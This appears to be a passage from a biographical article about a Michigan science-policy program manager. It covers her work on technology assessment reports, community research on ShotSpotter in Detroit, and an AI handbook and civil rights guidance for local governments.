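Kleinman also wrote *The Reactor Around the Corner*, published in November 2025, with six others. The Ford School calls it the project's fourth report. STPP produced it with the Fastest Path to Zero Initiative, a group in the university's nuclear engineering department that works on zero-carbon energy. The report is mostly about small modular reactors, which produce about a third as much electricity as a conventional reactor. Developers hope to assemble them from factory-made parts, and promise lower upfront costs, less waste and safety systems that work without outside power.

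Lewis and colleagues accepted that the reactors could benefit countries and communities, but they expected serious harms without strong governance. They thought the industry was likely to widen global disparities, favor markets over the public good, and overlook local and Indigenous knowledge. They also expected it to worsen environmental injustice and break its promises of local development.

They asked for governance to be in place before the reactors spread, whereas the facial recognition team had asked for a ban. Their proposals extend to the uranium supply chain and, according to Fastest Path to Zero's *New nuclear requires strong governance to avoid making old mistakes*, include protection for communities near mines as well as reactors. Their choice of cases was also wider. According to Michigan Engineering's *New nuclear requires strong governance to avoid making old mistakes* (2025),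 the 40 case studies included regulations that had worked. This partly answers the objection that the method is used only to find failures. It is too early to check the predictions because they depend on widespread adoption.

### Who did what

The author notes describe people's backgrounds and posts but do not specify who did what. Students and early-career researchers come first in the author lists. In the first three reports, Kleinman is next to last and Parthasarathy last. This order is consistent with a supervisory role for Kleinman but does not prove one. The clearest outside description is a 2021 Michigan News article, which includes her in the research team for the vaccine report.

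Parthasarathy seems to have been the project's main public voice. The University of Michigan Technology Assessment Project's main page quotes her, not Kleinman, including her description of school facial recognition as "a trojan horse". She also spoke to *Nature* about the language model research in 2022, according to the Ford School's *STPP TAP*.

According to the notes, in 2020 Kleinman was STPP's program manager and a lecturer at the university's School of Education. She had also been program manager for clinical and basic science education at the Medical School, a job missing from her official STPP biography. The notes include no dates for it, but she probably held it during the otherwise undocumented years between 2011 and 2018.

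The language model report includes a chapter on publishers' control of research, a subject close to her library work on authors' rights, but nothing in the notes shows that she wrote it. The chapter's conclusions, like those of the other reports, belong to all the authors.

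## Managing director of STPP since 2021: partnerships, advice on AI and civic posts

As managing director, Kleinman oversees STPP's daily management and sets its strategic direction, according to the program. Parthasarathy, a professor, is still the director. *STPP in the Community* describes a similar division of work across the program, in which faculty influence policy through research, writing, teaching and testimony to Congress, while staff work with students and community groups. The division isn't strict, since Kleinman co-authored all four technology assessment reports. Neither source specifies which decisions are hers and which are Parthasarathy's.

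The Ford School of Public Policy also lists Kristin Burgard, the partnerships coordinator, and Mandy Gagel, project manager of the Michigan Initiative for Science and Technology Policy, among the staff. In November 2024 STPP announced plans for a fellowship in which early-career scientists and engineers would learn about state policymaking and help with it. Kleinman was probably involved, given her post, but the public record does not document it.

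### Research for community partners

Kleinman's library consultations began with a problem a patron brought her. STPP's Community Partnerships Initiative works similarly with organizations, many of them in Detroit. She told the Ford School in December 2023 that the partners entirely guided the research, and that STPP gave them policy memos, FAQs and one-page summaries instead of academic articles.

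Kleinman helped write a guide to such work, the *Community Partnerships Playbook* (Cutler, Kleinman and colleagues, 2024), with staff from three of the partners: Detroit Disability Power, the Detroit Justice Center and We the People Michigan. STPP staff first meet with a partner to find out where its concerns match the program's expertise. STPP then pays students to review existing research and write it up in the form the partner needs. The program often does no original research for these projects, because academic studies are slow and advocacy groups usually need help right away.

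The playbook's main argument is that residents and community organizations have expertise that researchers should treat as equal to their own. In a project on hiring algorithms, for example, STPP contributed research on how such software can be biased. Detroit Disability Power knew the existing discrimination law and how to make materials accessible, and some of its members had looked for work with a disability.

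According to STPP's list of partnership publications, STPP wrote evidence-based answers to common attacks on public investment in fiber internet networks at the request of Detroit's digital equity office. This is the clearest record of a partner's request, and it also shows a drawback of letting partners choose the question. The office wanted a reply to its critics, which is narrower than finding out whether they were right.

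### ShotSpotter in Detroit

The best-documented partnership concerns ShotSpotter, a microphone system that alerts police to possible gunshots. Detroit has used it since 2021. In June 2022 Jillian Mammino, a master's student at the Ford School, finished a policy brief, *Acoustic Gunshot Detection Systems* (Mammino, 2022), on whether such systems work. One of her criticisms was that the company counted an error only when the system missed or misplaced a verified gunshot, according to STPP's *U-M policy brief raises concerns about acoustic gunshot detection systems* (2022). A false alarm set off by a firework would therefore not lower the accuracy score. The brief offered communities four possible responses: a ban, a moratorium, community oversight, or a technology assessment with public deliberation.

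We the People Michigan was then campaigning against a plan to spend pandemic relief funds on expanding the system. It had to organize quickly on a subject it knew little about, so STPP briefed the group's staff. In September 2022 the group turned Mammino's brief into a two-page flyer and an infographic, which urged the city council to reject $7 million in spending and end the contract. It is unclear from the sources whether the group had asked for the brief before Mammino wrote it. According to Cutler and colleagues, policymakers had been dismissing Detroiters' testimony against ShotSpotter as "just a story", and published research was harder to dismiss.

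The city kept the system despite the campaign. By March 2026 the city had spent $7 million on it, according to Michigan Advance's *As Detroit weighs renewal, ShotSpotter data raises cost-benefit questions* (2026). That May, with the contract up for renewal, STPP published a one-page summary by John Blake, *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims* (2026). It compared three of the company's marketing claims with research, mostly a new study of Detroit by Dawson Kinsman and colleagues.

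That study found no meaningful change in how quickly police responded and no effect on arrests for shootings. Blake also writes that only two of nearly 6,000 alerts in Detroit had led to an arrest. That rate is so far below the 5 percent he cites for Houston that the two cities may have counted differently. Calls to 911 about gunshots fell by 42.1 percent after the system was introduced, then began to rise again. Blake concluded that police were learning of no more gunfire than before, but 911 calls alone cannot show that, because some alerts may be for shots that nobody reported.

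The summary quoted SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, as saying that faster responses help police reach victims and that alerts help them find evidence. Blake tested only part of this, by looking at response times and arrests. SoundThinking's *The Real Math Behind Detroit's Gunshot Detection Debate* defended the company with the case of a nine-year-old girl who was grazed by a bullet at home in October 2024. The alert reached police before any 911 call. Such cases show that the system sometimes gives police the first warning, but not how often that changes what happens to the victim.

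STPP followed the summary in June with a memo on other ways to spend the money, including summer jobs for young people and ShotStopper, the city's community violence intervention program. On June 30 the council voted 5–4 to renew the contract for $2.1 million, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026). Osborne and Herak (2026) reported in *Detroit City Council renews ShotSpotter after emotional testimony, heated council debate* that the extension was for nine months. Some council members asked sharp questions about cost and effectiveness, the two subjects of STPP's work, but no source attributes those questions to STPP's influence.

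In August 2023 Kleinman told Bridge Detroit that data the news site had obtained did not settle whether ShotSpotter was accurate. The company relied on police to flag bad alerts, she said, so it counted only the errors that police could prove. Detroit also did not know where its ShotSpotter sensors were. STPP's *Kleinman comments on DPD use of ShotSpotter* (2025) quotes her as saying in December of that year that a city "absolutely needs to know" where its surveillance devices are. She thought the public should generally know too.

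SoundThinking replied that it does not give sensor locations to any customer, to protect the people who host the devices and prevent tampering. It added that Detroit itself defines the coverage areas, according to Governing. Protecting hosts and preventing tampering are stronger reasons not to publish a map than not to show one to the city in confidence.

The dispute also complicates the idea of community expertise. SoundThinking quoted a Detroit block club member who supported the system "100%", because police would get an alert even if nobody called. That member knows the neighborhood as well as an organizer does. STPP works with organizations that have what Kleinman called "an equity or social justice lens", so its partners will tend to present one side of such a disagreement.

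### The AI handbook for local governments

STPP and the Michigan Municipal League, an association that serves the state's local governments, published the *Artificial Intelligence Handbook for Local Government* in September 2024. Trevor Odelberg wrote it, and Kleinman and Burgard are among its eight listed contributors. The handbook draws on guidelines from more than 15 city, state and national governments and is meant for anyone who works in local government, whatever their technical background.

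Odelberg sorts AI tools into four levels of risk. A spelling and grammar assistant is low risk and needs few precautions. A chatbot is medium risk, so residents should know they are using one and staff should supervise it. Tools for health, safety, education, transportation, employment or law enforcement are high risk and also need documentation, a way to report problems and periodic checks by a person. Officials should not use tools at the fourth level, "unacceptable", which includes real-time AI surveillance of public spaces and AI-generated video or images.

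To place a tool, officials work through a ten-step checklist:

1. Establish what goes into the tool, what comes out, and whether anyone can explain its decisions.
2. Consider what a failure would cost people, and whether the tool could discriminate.
3. Check the quality of the training data and the protection of private data.
4. Check that the tool complies with the law, including on intellectual property.
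5. Make sure that people can review its output, report problems and take over if it fails.
6. Choose measures of performance and plan regular reviews.
7. Plan how to document its use and report incidents.
8. Train the staff who will use it.
9. Plan how to retire it and what to do with its data.
10. Rate the overall risk, then decide whether and how to use the tool.

Odelberg does not apply the checklist to a real decision, but one of his case studies describes errors it might have caught. In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency replaced a 30-year-old system for screening claims with software called MiDAS. The number of people suspected of fraud soon rose fivefold. Later investigations found that between 2013 and 2015 the software had wrongly identified fraud in 85 percent of 40,195 cases, or about 34,000.

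An official who considered the consequences of failure would have seen that a false accusation could do serious financial harm to someone who had just lost a job. The data check would have found missing, corrupt or incomplete records. MiDAS would have failed the check for human review because it ran mostly without it. Regular monitoring might also have led someone to ask why suspected fraud had suddenly increased fivefold.

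Odelberg's advice leaves unclear what the agency should have decided. MiDAS seems to belong at the high level, where he allows a tool with enough safeguards. Yet one of the lessons he draws from the case is that agencies should not use such tools "in high-risk cases" at all. An official who wants to automate benefits decisions could find support for either answer.

His example of success is Grove City, Ohio, a city of about 41,000 people. In October 2023 it adopted an AI policy under which it approves tools one by one. It has since added a chatbot, a writing assistant and cybersecurity software that its small staff would have struggled to do without.

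Kleinman presented much of this material to the Michigan Municipal League's 2024 convention. Her slides, *AI For Local Governments & Municipalities* (Kleinman, 2024), listed nine areas of concern, from civil rights to accuracy, along with successful uses, such as in Chattanooga, Tennessee, which cut traffic delays on one route by 32 percent. Her final advice was "Start with policy", which is what Grove City did. She also said the AI then under discussion was not intelligent, original or self-aware, but her advice does not depend on that, because even a highly capable system can be the wrong way to decide who gets benefits.

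### The 2025 keynote

On July 16, 2025, Kleinman gave the keynote at a forum on AI in state and local government. The forum was hosted by a council of local government and education leaders within the Michigan Department of Civil Rights. She presented the handbook and acknowledged that some public uses of AI had succeeded, according to STPP's *Kleinman gives keynote on AI regulation at Michigan civil rights forum* (2025). But she said that agencies often use AI as "a technical solution to a social problem". She added that when things go wrong, the technology is not always at fault, and often "it's the choice to use a technology at all rather than humans".

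This goes further than the handbook. Its checklist helps officials decide whether a tool is too risky, but includes no step for considering whether they need one or whether spending the same money on staff would do more good. The playbook had already made a similar argument about software that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. Some places use it instead of cash bail in the hope of making decisions fairer, but a tool trained on biased records can repeat the bias.

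Addell Austin Anderson of the civil rights department said Michigan agencies were exploring AI to deliver services better, streamline their work and meet residents' needs. The National Academies' *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI* gives the example of translating public meetings live into several languages so that more people can take part. In Los Angeles, a pilot program used AI to identify households at risk of losing their homes and put 800 families in touch with help. According to Odelberg, more than 86 percent of those contacted kept their housing, though he gives no figure for similar families the program did not reach.

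If a town cannot afford interpreters, residents who don't speak English may have to choose between an imperfect machine translation and no translation at all. But Kleinman's argument is much stronger where software replaces someone's judgment about a person's income or freedom. MiDAS is a good example, although it replaced an older computer system. It lacked staff to examine each accusation before the state acted on it.

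### Michigan's AI principles since 2024

The forum also discussed principles that the Michigan Civil Rights Commission (2024) had adopted on October 21, 2024. According to MIRS's *Civil Rights Commission Adopts AI Bill Of Rights Guidelines* (2024), the vote was unanimous, and the commission based its five guidelines on the White House's AI Bill of Rights. Under the principles, AI systems should not discriminate and should collect only the data they strictly need, and people should know when an agency is using AI and be able to choose a human alternative where feasible. The commission also wanted legislation against algorithmic discrimination and a task force to monitor data collection.

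The steps on record since then are mostly guidance. In March 2026 STPP produced *Guidance for Recognizing Artificial Intelligence in Case Intakes* for the civil rights department, which investigates discrimination complaints. In it, Olivia David, a doctoral student, suggests questions that could reveal whether AI played a part in a case. Staff might ask job applicants whether they had to play computer games or record video answers, and ask people who were arrested whether facial recognition had identified them. These questions are useful because a person who loses a job because of an algorithm may never learn that one was used. Another of her suggested signs, odd grammar or word choice in an employer's messages, is less reliable, since current AI models usually write fluently and people make mistakes too.

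In June 2026 the department held an online summit on civil rights and algorithms. One speaker, Brian Krantz of the Michigan Economic Development Corporation, recommended the commission's principles to local governments and said that reviewers must be able to override an AI system and explain important decisions. The department's director, John Johnson, said its enforcement division was exploring AI tools. States Newsroom's *Panelists call for guardrails, offer guidance* (2026) mentions no state law that puts the principles into effect.

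Searches found no signed article or legislative testimony by Kleinman on AI from 2025 or 2026, and no public statement by her on generative AI in universities. Her public views on AI from those years come from the keynote, and her comments on surveillance in Detroit are limited to a few remarks to reporters.

### Transportation, the library board and a podcast

Kleinman has also served in local government. After finishing her dissertation, she joined Ann Arbor's Transportation Commission, which she later chaired. She told the Ford School that she was especially proud of pushing for Healthy Streets, a pandemic program that city staff had designed but that seemed unlikely to go ahead. In March 2020 the Ann Arbor District Library's board appointed her to a vacant seat, and voters elected her that November.

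Kleinman has co-hosted *Ann Arbor AF*, a podcast about local government, with Jessica Letaw. She said she wanted listeners to learn enough about how the city works to know "which levers to push on". STPP has published a two-page guide for Detroiters with the same aim, explaining how items reach the city council's agenda and how to comment on them. In an episode about widening a bridge, Kleinman used ideas from STPP to argue that elected officials were dismissing the expertise of people who had to get through the intersection every day. Those people know where crossing feels dangerous, though the city still needs engineers to work out how a wider bridge would affect traffic.

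In June 2026, her STPP biography listed her as a current library trustee and podcast co-host and as a "past chair" of the Transportation Commission, but didn't specify whether she was still a member of the commission. The podcast scheduled its first live recording for March 10, 2026, according to the Ford School's *Ann Arbor AF* page.
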